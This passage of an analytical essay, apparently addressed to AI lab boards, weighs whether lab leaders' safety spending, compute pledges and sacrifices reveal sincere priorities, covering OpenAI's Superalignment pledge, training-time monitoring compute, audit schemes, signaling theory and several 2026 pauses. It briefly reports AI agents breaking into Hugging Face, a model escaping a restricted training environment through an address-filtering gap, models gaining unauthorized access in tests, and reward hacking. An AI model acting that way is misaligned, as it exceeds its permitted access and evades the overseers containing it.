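| July 2023, later paragraph | The new team and many others | The same | The same, over four years |
| Reply to the senators, 2024 | The whole company | AI safety | Compute "we had secured," over several years |
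| Altman's post, August 2024 | The whole company | "Safety efforts" | "The computing resources" |

OpenAI's point about the teams was fair, since the original announcement expected many to contribute. But that announcement was about superintelligence and treated the safety of current products as separate work. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving medical advice toward its commitment. Altman's version also left out "secured to date," so it reads like a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

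### Twenty percent of what?

The missing phrase matters a great deal at a fast-growing company. A lab might use 1 unit of compute in its first year, then 3, 9 and 27 in the next three, for a total of 40, and promise 20% to safety.

| What the promise means | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute | Share in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 8 units | 20% | 20% |
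| 20% of the first year's amount, given every year | 0.8 units | 2% | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, given once and spread evenly over four years | 0.2 units | 0.5% | 5% |

The most generous reading is worth 40 times the least generous. It is realistic for compute spending to triple every year. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

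OpenAI's original wording fits the second or third row better than the first. One of Kahn's sources said the company never settled how to calculate the 20%, and never told the team whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The team existed for only about ten months, so the last column is the right comparison. The reported 1–2% is well below even the lowest figure there, 5%. Only a plan that saved most of the compute for later could explain such a low share. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say that it has not broken the literal promise. A reasonable case for waiting is that compute will be more plentiful later and the models most worth studying do not exist yet. Gan's model supports spending early instead, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. In either case, OpenAI did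 not tell the team that it was waiting, and it then disbanded the team.

The refusals are good evidence that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI's leaders ranked this work below other uses of the chips. They are weaker evidence of whether Altman meant the pledge when the company made it. He may have meant it and then found a more urgent use for the chips every quarter. A director who asked how much compute the team had requested and received could have noticed the shortfall by the end of 2023.

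### OpenAI's second 20%

In August 2026, when it announced a pause in some of its training, OpenAI published another figure of 20%, unrelated to the first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI put the system's compute use at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored," and said that it varied a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training.

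OpenAI's monitoring system covers training by trial and error and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools, as well as any tool use by Astra, then the company's most worrying unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that the company did not say what share of its total compute the monitored work uses. Monitoring would use another 2% of total compute if that share were 10%, and another 8% if it were 40%.

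Retellings soon left out what the 20% was measured against. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, for example, mentioned only "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring." Anyone who remembered the 2023 pledge might conclude that OpenAI was finally keeping it.

The monitoring is still a real expense, and OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. But OpenAI introduced the system after its agents had broken into another company's computers. A purely strategic leader would also pay a good deal to prevent a second break-in, so the spending is weak evidence of motive.

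### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work as a whole used 6% of its AI research compute during July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

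That 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan found that in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research and development took 73% of a lab's compute, 6% of that would be a little over 4% of the total. A single week may also be unusual, because a large training run starting or finishing can change every share.

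Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that looks small. It plans to let embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) monitor such figures, which would make the figures far more credible. It also said it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. The board could turn that expectation into a commitment by asking Amodei to write down now what share safety would get in that case.

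### When good safety work needs few chips

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total effort. The objection is fair, since a researcher might spend three months designing a test for deception that runs in an afternoon. A lab that gives safety 3% of its compute could easily be doing better work than one that gives it 10%, and ranking labs by this number would reward labs that waste compute.

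The objection is much weaker when a leader refuses requests. If safety work needs few resources, granting every request proves little about a leader's priorities, but a leader who refuses even those requests has put safety very low on the list. In any case, the Superalignment team's plan needed a lot of resources, because it aimed to build an automated researcher and then run it on "vast amounts of compute."

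Other labs' safety work may be heading the same way. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When AI agents do the research, chips replace some of the staff, and a safety team with many people but little compute will fall behind the teams it is meant to check. The share of compute will therefore probably become a better measure over the next few years.

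Staff time can be scarcer than chips. According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. That may be enough if the software ranks the transcripts well. The board could test the ranking by having staff read a random sample of 200 flagged transcripts that people had not reviewed.

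### How spending figures mislead

The easiest way to raise a safety figure is to choose a different definition. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a method for checking whether labs have really slowed down, and illustrated it with an imaginary lab. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that catch misuse, and 4% for research that hardly improves capabilities. A further 2% serves customers but also produces training data, and 7% is idle. Assume that the 4% of research is all safety research. The lab could then truthfully publish any of these figures:

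- **4%**, counting only that research, as a share of all compute
- **6%**, counting the same research as a share of research compute
- **8%**, adding the misuse classifiers
- **18%**, adding 10 points of capability research that also makes models more reliable.

The last figure is the hardest to judge. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI's August statement listed work on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score instead of doing the task. Customers who pay for working code also want less reward hacking. Dean and Larsen classify anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Their rule is meant to stop labs from hiding capability research, but it would understate an honest lab's safety effort. A separate category for work that does both is better for judging priorities. A leader who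 cared only about profit would fund much of that category anyway, so spending on safety research that doesn't benefit the product is more revealing.

Managers can also relabel existing work. If the safety share jumps from 5% to 9% in a quarter when the safety team got no new people or chips, some projects have probably changed category. Counting chips without adjusting for speed can also overstate the safety share. If a lab assigns 10% of its chips to safety, but those chips run at a quarter of the speed of the rest, they supply less than 3% of its computing power. A lab can also leave out capability research that it runs on outside computers, which shrinks the total and makes the safety share look larger. Dean and Larsen warn that a lab can omit outside compute or misclassify work without anyone deliberately lying.

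### A minimum disclosure

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a lab would log every job on its chips, along with the chip type, time and chip-hours used. For research jobs it would also record the owner, the code and the data. The lab would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. A board mainly interested in safety spending could start with a shorter quarterly version.

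| What the lab reports | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Total compute, including rented chips, converted to one standard unit | Compare the cluster logs with suppliers' invoices and the list of chips |
| Shares for customers, capability research, safety research, work that does both, monitoring and idle chips | Add up the logged jobs and look for chip-hours that no category covers |
| Safety research in standard units, now and a year earlier | Apply today's definitions to last year's logs |
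| Thirty safety projects chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked | Read the code and data, and talk to the owner |
| Compute that safety teams and other teams requested, received and waited for | Match the requests to the logs, and ask the people who made them |
| Changes in definitions, and known errors | Recalculate the previous quarter |

Dean and Larsen suggest checking 30 projects. If 10% of the compute labeled "safety" really goes to product work, a random draw of that size has about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. The auditor has to make the draw, and needs enough technical skill to recognize a product experiment labeled as safety work.

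Auditing only the totals would not be enough to measure safety spending. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra precautions, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm the change in their example, a cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is 6 points of total compute, it is larger than the imaginary lab's entire share for safety research, so an auditor cannot work out that share from the remainder.

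Labs can reasonably object to publishing their total compute, because competitors might be able to infer from it when a large training run is under way. They could publish the shares and give the totals only to the board and the auditor. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosure where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial filings. They expect that chief executives and directors would then check the numbers much more carefully themselves, for fear of signing something false.

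## Which sacrifices are evidence of sincerity

A rich lab can fund a lot of safety research without giving up anything its leader cares about. Delaying a model or turning down a contract for safety reasons may be stronger evidence of sincerity, but only if a leader who didn't care about safety would have decided differently.

### When a cost separates the two types

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a diploma could be useful to employers even if students learned nothing. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. It pays 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. Studying is easier for able workers, so the effort of earning a diploma is equivalent to losing 0.75 in wages for them and 1.5 for the others. An able worker nets 1.25 by studying, which is better than 1. A less able worker would net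 only 0.5, and so doesn't study. If the diploma took half as much effort, everyone would get one and the employer would learn nothing from it.

For a lab leader, let c be the cost of a safety measure and R the gain from being believed, in recruits, customers or lighter regulation. Let v be what the safety itself is worth to a sincere leader. A strategic leader gains R and pays c, so will act only if R is at least as large as c. A sincere leader also gains v, and will pay up to R + v. The measure therefore separates the two only if

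R < c ≤ R + v

If R is $300 million and v is $500 million, only costs between $300 million and $800 million tell the two leaders apart.

| Cost of the measure | Sincere leader's net gain | Strategic leader's net gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $600 million | $100 million | Both |
| $600 million | $200 million | –$300 million | Only the sincere leader |
| $900 million | –$100 million | –$600 million | Neither |

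The last row means that refusing an enormous sacrifice is not evidence of insincerity. The inequality also puts a minimum on v. A leader who pays $600 million when R is $300 million must value the added safety at $300 million or more.

In practice nobody knows R exactly. Suppose an observer thinks it is equally likely to be any value from $100 million to $700 million. Half of all strategic leaders would then make a $400 million sacrifice, and so would every sincere leader with the same v as before, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A $600 million sacrifice has a ratio of 6, because only one in six strategic leaders would make it.

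R also depends on who finds out about the sacrifice. Hart's six-week delay cost $300 million. If Hart announces it and earns $300 million worth of goodwill, a strategic leader would have been just as willing to wait. If only the board knows, most of that goodwill disappears, and the delay is much better evidence. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) draws a similar distinction between signals that companies design for an audience and "natural" ones that come from ordinary work. It also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once companies know that others reward it. Directors can see decisions that nobody announced, and should usually give them more weight than the ones in press releases.

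### Why a higher valuation makes gestures cheaper

Suppose a reputation for safety adds 0.1% to a lab's market value. For a lab worth $60 billion, R is $60 million, and with v still at $500 million, any sacrifice between $60 million and $560 million is informative. Once the lab is worth $1 trillion, R is $1 billion, and the informative range is $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A $300 million delay was good evidence when the lab was smaller, but now a strategic leader would accept it for the reputation alone.

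Delays also become more expensive as a lab grows. If the cost of the same delay rose in proportion to the lab's value, it would reach $5 billion, more than even the sincere leader in this example would pay. The leader of a very valuable lab can therefore have many inexpensive gestures to choose from, a few sacrifices that almost no leader would accept, and little in between. That middle range would widen again if the leader came to value safety more as the models became more dangerous, which one would hope for in a sincere leader.

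### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy research center, sorted costly signals into four kinds. It mainly concerned governments trying to avoid misunderstandings over military AI, but one of its case studies covered AI companies. It later caused a quarrel on OpenAI's board because a director had co-written it. The examples in the table apply the four kinds to labs.

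| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Example | How a strategic leader could get out of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | Naming a danger threshold at which it will stop training | Revise the promise before it takes effect |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Building a secure testing facility | Build one that the business needed anyway |
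| Installment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Giving outside evaluators continuing access | Cut back once people stop paying attention |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though later gains can offset it | Research into models that people can interpret | Pick research that will also help sales |

Promises are the easiest of these to misjudge because, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* observed, everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* noted that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

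### Five questions about a sacrifice

The inequality suggests five questions to ask whenever a lab says it has given something up:

- Who pays? If stockholders bear the cost and the chief executive gets the praise, a strategic leader may be generous with other people's money.
- Can the leader undo it? A lab that holds a model back for two months loses two months of sales, not the value of the model.
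- Did the leader have a choice? If a regulator, a lawsuit or a broken system would have forced the same decision, both types would have made it.
- Would a purely commercial rival do the same? Any ordinary business benefit, such as avoiding a lawsuit, reduces c. The conduct of competitors in a similar position gives a rough idea of how much.
- Does it bind later leaders? A leader who hands a veto to someone else gives up the chance to change course when the cost rises, and that also protects the commitment against drift.

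All five concern what the leader expected when making the decision, because in hindsight a failed gamble can look like a great sacrifice and a successful one can look like clever marketing.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished its first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it until 2023, according to tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP* (2025). In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took most of the new chatbot market. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost and credited Anthropic with showing that it wanted to avoid the kind of hasty competition that ChatGPT seemed to set off.

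On the charitable view, Anthropic's leaders had a working product, worried that launching it would start a race, and let another company launch first. Nobody forced them to wait. The company was little known, so it could not expect much public praise, and it could not regain the lead it lost among consumers.

But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so the leaders may have expected to lose very little. A small research company with few chips and no experience of consumer products had ordinary reasons to wait. It also had a narrower audience to please, because many of its early backers and recruits cared deeply about AI safety. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about one of the company's later models, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, though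 this was never a firm public commitment.

Anthropic's decision to delay a launch in the summer of 2022 is modest evidence of what its leaders wanted then. It is little evidence of what they would do now, because a delay would cost much more. The decision also didn't commit anyone to future delays, and Anthropic went on to compete for the lead. The most useful document would be a forecast from that summer of what an early launch might earn, since a small forecast would mean the sacrifice was small.

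### Refusing the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic refused in late February 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon made the designation, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge blocked the designation in March and later made the order permanent.

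The contract was small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The designation was much more dangerous because it could have driven away customers who also worked for the military, and Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused. All the pressure was to give in. Anthropic's later court victory reduced the damage, but the company could not count on winning in February.

A strategic leader might still have refused. The dispute made Anthropic popular with people who distrusted the administration, and its phone app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Giving in might also have driven away employees and recruits. But such a leader would have found it hard to predict that this goodwill would outweigh a conflict with the federal government.

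OpenAI is an imperfect comparison. It reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, but said the agreement protected the same two limits. If it did, a more flexible negotiator could have kept those limits without the dispute. But Anthropic gave up something its main rival would not if OpenAI's protections were weaker in practice.

The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about these two uses, or about keeping control over their own terms. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a dangerous model that was nearly ready to launch. In the same week, the company dropped its promise to pause training. A leader who makes a large sacrifice for one value may not make one for another, so directors should ask exactly what a sacrifice protected.

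### Restricting Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic withheld the most capable model it had built from most of its customers, which looks like a large sacrifice. No rule required the company to do this, and the decision gave defenders time, as one would expect of a leader worried about the damage.

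The commercial cost of limiting Mythos's release may have been much lower than it appears. Anthropic's chips were scarce, so any not serving Mythos could serve paying customers of other models. The limited release also reduced the risk of being blamed for a major cyberattack and gave the company a relationship with important customers. It was strong publicity too, because calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound powerful.

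The warnings had some basis, although critics called them hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The restriction was temporary. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published on June 9, Anthropic announced the general release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

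Two months of restricted sales are therefore a better measure of the cost than the model's full value. Other labs have since made similar choices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models first to selected partners. Perhaps Anthropic set a good example, or perhaps any sensible company would restrict a model that might expose it to enormous lawsuits. Either way, a restricted release of a hacking model is now weak evidence about the priorities of the leader who orders it.

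### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, a different model, because of what Astra could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown.

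On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold as well, without giving a start date. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research."

OpenAI's two-week pause in training was in large part hard to avoid. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident but said the incident had made them more urgent. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that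 lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A strategic chief executive would therefore have had good reasons to stop for two weeks, and would have wanted credit for it.

Still, OpenAI had some choice. It acted on preliminary evidence that Astra "may" have crossed the threshold, although its managers could have asked for more tests or changed the definition. Keeping a promise once it becomes burdensome is better evidence of sincerity than making one. The company also moved safety and alignment work into the new secure systems before other research. Few outsiders would have noticed if it had done the opposite, so this small decision may be stronger evidence of sincerity than the announced pause.

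Holding the run could be the largest sacrifice, depending on how long OpenAI held it and what it gave up. If the run was not ready to start, holding it sacrificed nothing. A director could compare the schedule from before the incident with the actual start date, and ask who decided that the evidence of alignment was good enough.

The August measures did not solve the problem. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026), and OpenAI paused training again (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). The leaders may have resumed too early because they were impatient, or because their engineers believed the repairs would hold. The board could largely settle which by asking whether the security staff had wanted more than two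 weeks in August.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) pointed out that their essay named no outside party to verify such measures. Altman and Brockman may be right about the cost, but readers have no evidence of it beyond their statement.

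Anthropic acted much the same way that summer. After its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as well as outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to the newsletter The Signal. Yet Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. When two rivals both stop part of their training after an incident, the pauses reflect the incidents more than either leader's sincerity. A pause before any incident, or one that continues after press coverage fades, would be better evidence.

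### What the pacing essays commit Anthropic to

Amodei has published two essays on slowing AI development, which he calls pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that labs admit outside evaluators, that labs and governments in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes the outline of a law and lists measures that Anthropic had taken by itself. Only those measures require Anthropic to give anything up now, so they deserve separate treatment.

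| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | METR, SecureBio and Accenture are working inside the company |
| A delay of at least six weeks before it starts pretraining its next model | Anthropic | Announced, with a possible extension in January |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment |
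| Common standards and limits on the pace of progress | Labs in democracies, with government support | A proposal |
| A legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Congress | A proposal |
| Coordination with China | Governments | Steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents |

The last three rows are weak evidence of sincerity, whatever their merits as policy. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." By that account, Anthropic would give up little in a joint slowdown, so a strategic leader could support it too. A slowdown also tends to favor whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

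Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the September essay, according to Karpf. This is weak evidence against the idea that the plan would simply lock in Anthropic's lead, because its rivals would then have reason to object. But expressing support required little of them, and a slowdown might help all the established labs against newcomers.

The six-week training delay is better evidence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic voluntarily gave up a real part of its lead.

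A skeptic would point out that protecting weights also protects the company's most valuable property, and that other research continued during the delay. Outsiders also never saw the original schedule. A lab that expected its chips to arrive late could announce a six-week delay without sacrificing anything. The evaluators inside Anthropic could check whether the delay changed the schedule by reading a training plan dated before the decision.

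The timing is also ambiguous, because the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A delay could upset new stockholders, which would make it a bigger sacrifice, but the money raised would also make it easier to afford. A director should find out when Anthropic made the decision and what it had told investors by then.

Admitting outside evaluators is an ongoing sacrifice, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported it as a lasting commitment. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but that would be much more noticeable than dropping the 14-day wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quoted Amodei as saying that the company had paused some model launches until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own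 staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The limit on internal use is particularly interesting because it slows down a lab that relies on AI for research, and customers would never have known. Its value as evidence depends on how many people lost access and for how long.

None of these measures clearly binds a later chief executive. Giving the trustees or the evaluators a veto over ending them would.

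### Sharing data and choosing limits

OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki admitted that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that this was more than Anthropic had shared.

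Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was "responding in kind." Brundage had recommended this kind of gradual exchange, in which each side shares a little more as trust grows, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Anthropic's disclosure is weaker evidence of motive than the first, because by then silence would have embarrassed the company.

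Pachocki also proposed that labs agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. A lab that made this promise could be sacrificing much less than it appears to. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures put two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, at almost the same loss of about 0.904, but at 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. The difference came from training after the first stage, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models more powerful by other means. Kaplan has an interest in criticizing a rival's measure, but the objection is sound, and it applies to any promise that restricts only one route to the same result.

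### Safety as a recruiting advantage

Amodei is unusually open about the benefits of looking responsible. In the November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes apply similar pressure.

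In terms of the inequality, Amodei is trying to raise R for the whole industry, so that even strategic leaders find safety worthwhile. If this works, the public will be safer, but outsiders will find it harder to identify the sincere leaders because everyone will adopt the same practices. A regulator should welcome this outcome, but a board that wants to know how its chief executive will act when safety is unpopular has to look for sacrifices that recruits and customers never hear about.

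In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. He also disputed part of Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. A list of the times Anthropic chose the money would help a board at least as much as Amodei's examples.

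### Hype and regulatory capture

Whenever a lab leader warns about AI, critics dismiss the frightening predictions as advertising and accuse the company of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to keep out its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations when Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, and Amodei acknowledged them in his September essay.

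The charge of hype is plausible because "our product is dangerously powerful" is also a sales pitch. But the warnings now rest partly on events that outsiders have examined, including the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei also made a checkable prediction in his September essay. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If models are nowhere near that capability by September 2027, his later warnings should carry less weight. He could still have been right even if no such attack happens, because safeguards might have prevented it.

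*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing labs that each receive private evidence of danger. Each lab suspects the other of exaggerating to slow it down, so even compelling warnings may fail to produce joint action. If a lab discloses only its most alarming evidence, rivals trust it less. Warnings are most credible when rivals can come close to checking the evidence themselves.

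Supporters of such laws respond to concerns about regulatory capture by saying that the laws exempt small companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described bills that apply only to labs with annual revenue of at least $500 million. It added that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them compliance costs. For example, a small company that builds on a large lab's model might face higher prices because of the rules.

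The details of Amodei's proposal offer a better test. Large companies often want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if they comply. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and any weakening of liability. He would also let the government block the most advanced models, including ones that a lab uses only internally. Those rules would burden Anthropic more than almost anyone else, so they are hard to explain as pure self-interest unless Amodei expects Congress to reject them.

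### Does the plan go far enough?

Many critics accept that Amodei is worried but complain that his plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The waiting-period estimates assume that the rule applies throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

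| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement.

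Lifland's estimate and Amodei's description of the delay as substantial can both be right. A six-week delay may be a large sacrifice for one company in a close race and still do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The size of the sacrifice is evidence of sincerity even if the delay did little for safety. But if Anthropic's other research continued almost normally, the company may have lost less than six weeks of its lead.

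Anthropic still rejects stopping alone, for much the same reason it gave when it dropped its promise to pause. In June 2026, it said that a credible slowdown needs several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another (Quartz, 2026). A leader who believes this puts little or no value on stopping alone, so v is close to zero for that action even if the leader cares deeply about safety. A strategic leader can say the same thing, so a board should test the belief by asking what evidence would change the leader's mind and which smaller sacrifices would still be worth making alone.

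Anthropic will soon face such a choice. According to Johnson, Amodei said the company could extend its six-week delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. Its directors could ask him now to write down what would count as satisfactory, how much each further week would cost, and who will judge the progress.

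## Learning from employees, resignations and whistleblowers

Amodei can tell Anthropic's directors whether its security work is going well, but the engineers who do the work will know first. Employees see when a test goes unfinished for lack of time or when someone cuts a warning from a draft. At Theranos, Wells Fargo and Boeing, staff wrote about the problems long before the directors understood them.

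### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. Industry regulators and the media exposed about 13% each, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

Most employees who know about a fraud have good reason to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim 15–30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

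The study could only count frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and never reported it. It also concerns lawbreaking, and a lab leader who keeps choosing to launch on schedule rather than test more may not be breaking any law. Nobody pays a reward for reporting that, so a board that waits for whistleblowers will probably learn of it too late.

### How a board can ask

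The directors should choose whom to interview. Each quarter, the safety committee could draw 12 names at random from a list of safety, security and testing staff, and add a few people who worked on the latest launch. A director or the board's own lawyer would interview each person alone. The random draw protects the people interviewed, because an invitation does not suggest that they complained. If 12 of the 120 people on a list know about a warning that never reached the board, the draw has a 74% chance of including at least one of them.

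An outside firm can run an anonymous survey every six months, asking the same questions each time and reporting no separate results for groups smaller than about eight. Directors also need to track who has left between surveys. If 14 people in a safety team of 30 think managers ignore their advice, and all 14 resign, the share of the team who think managers listen rises from 53% to 100%, although nothing has improved.

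Randomized response helps with questions that feel risky even in an anonymous survey, such as whether a manager has asked you to soften a safety finding. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A single "yes" reveals almost nothing, but the firm can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 60% say yes, that share is about 2 × 60% – 100% = 20%. The method is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for 400 people and 27 for 50, so it suits a lab's whole technical staff better than one safety team.

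Someone outside management should interview employees when they leave and again six months later, when they have a new job and no longer need a reference. The company should confirm in writing that confidentiality terms do not apply to conversations with its directors.

Hotline reports should go to the chair of the safety committee, bypassing the chief executive. The number of calls is hard to interpret. For example, the fall in complaints that Tolstedt reported at Wells Fargo could have meant less misconduct or less trust in the hotline. Survey answers on whether people would use the hotline can help distinguish between the two.

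### Asking about events

If a director asks employees whether safety comes first, their answers will depend on whether they like the chief executive. Questions about particular events produce answers that the director can check.

| Question that invites an impression | Question about an event |
|---|---|
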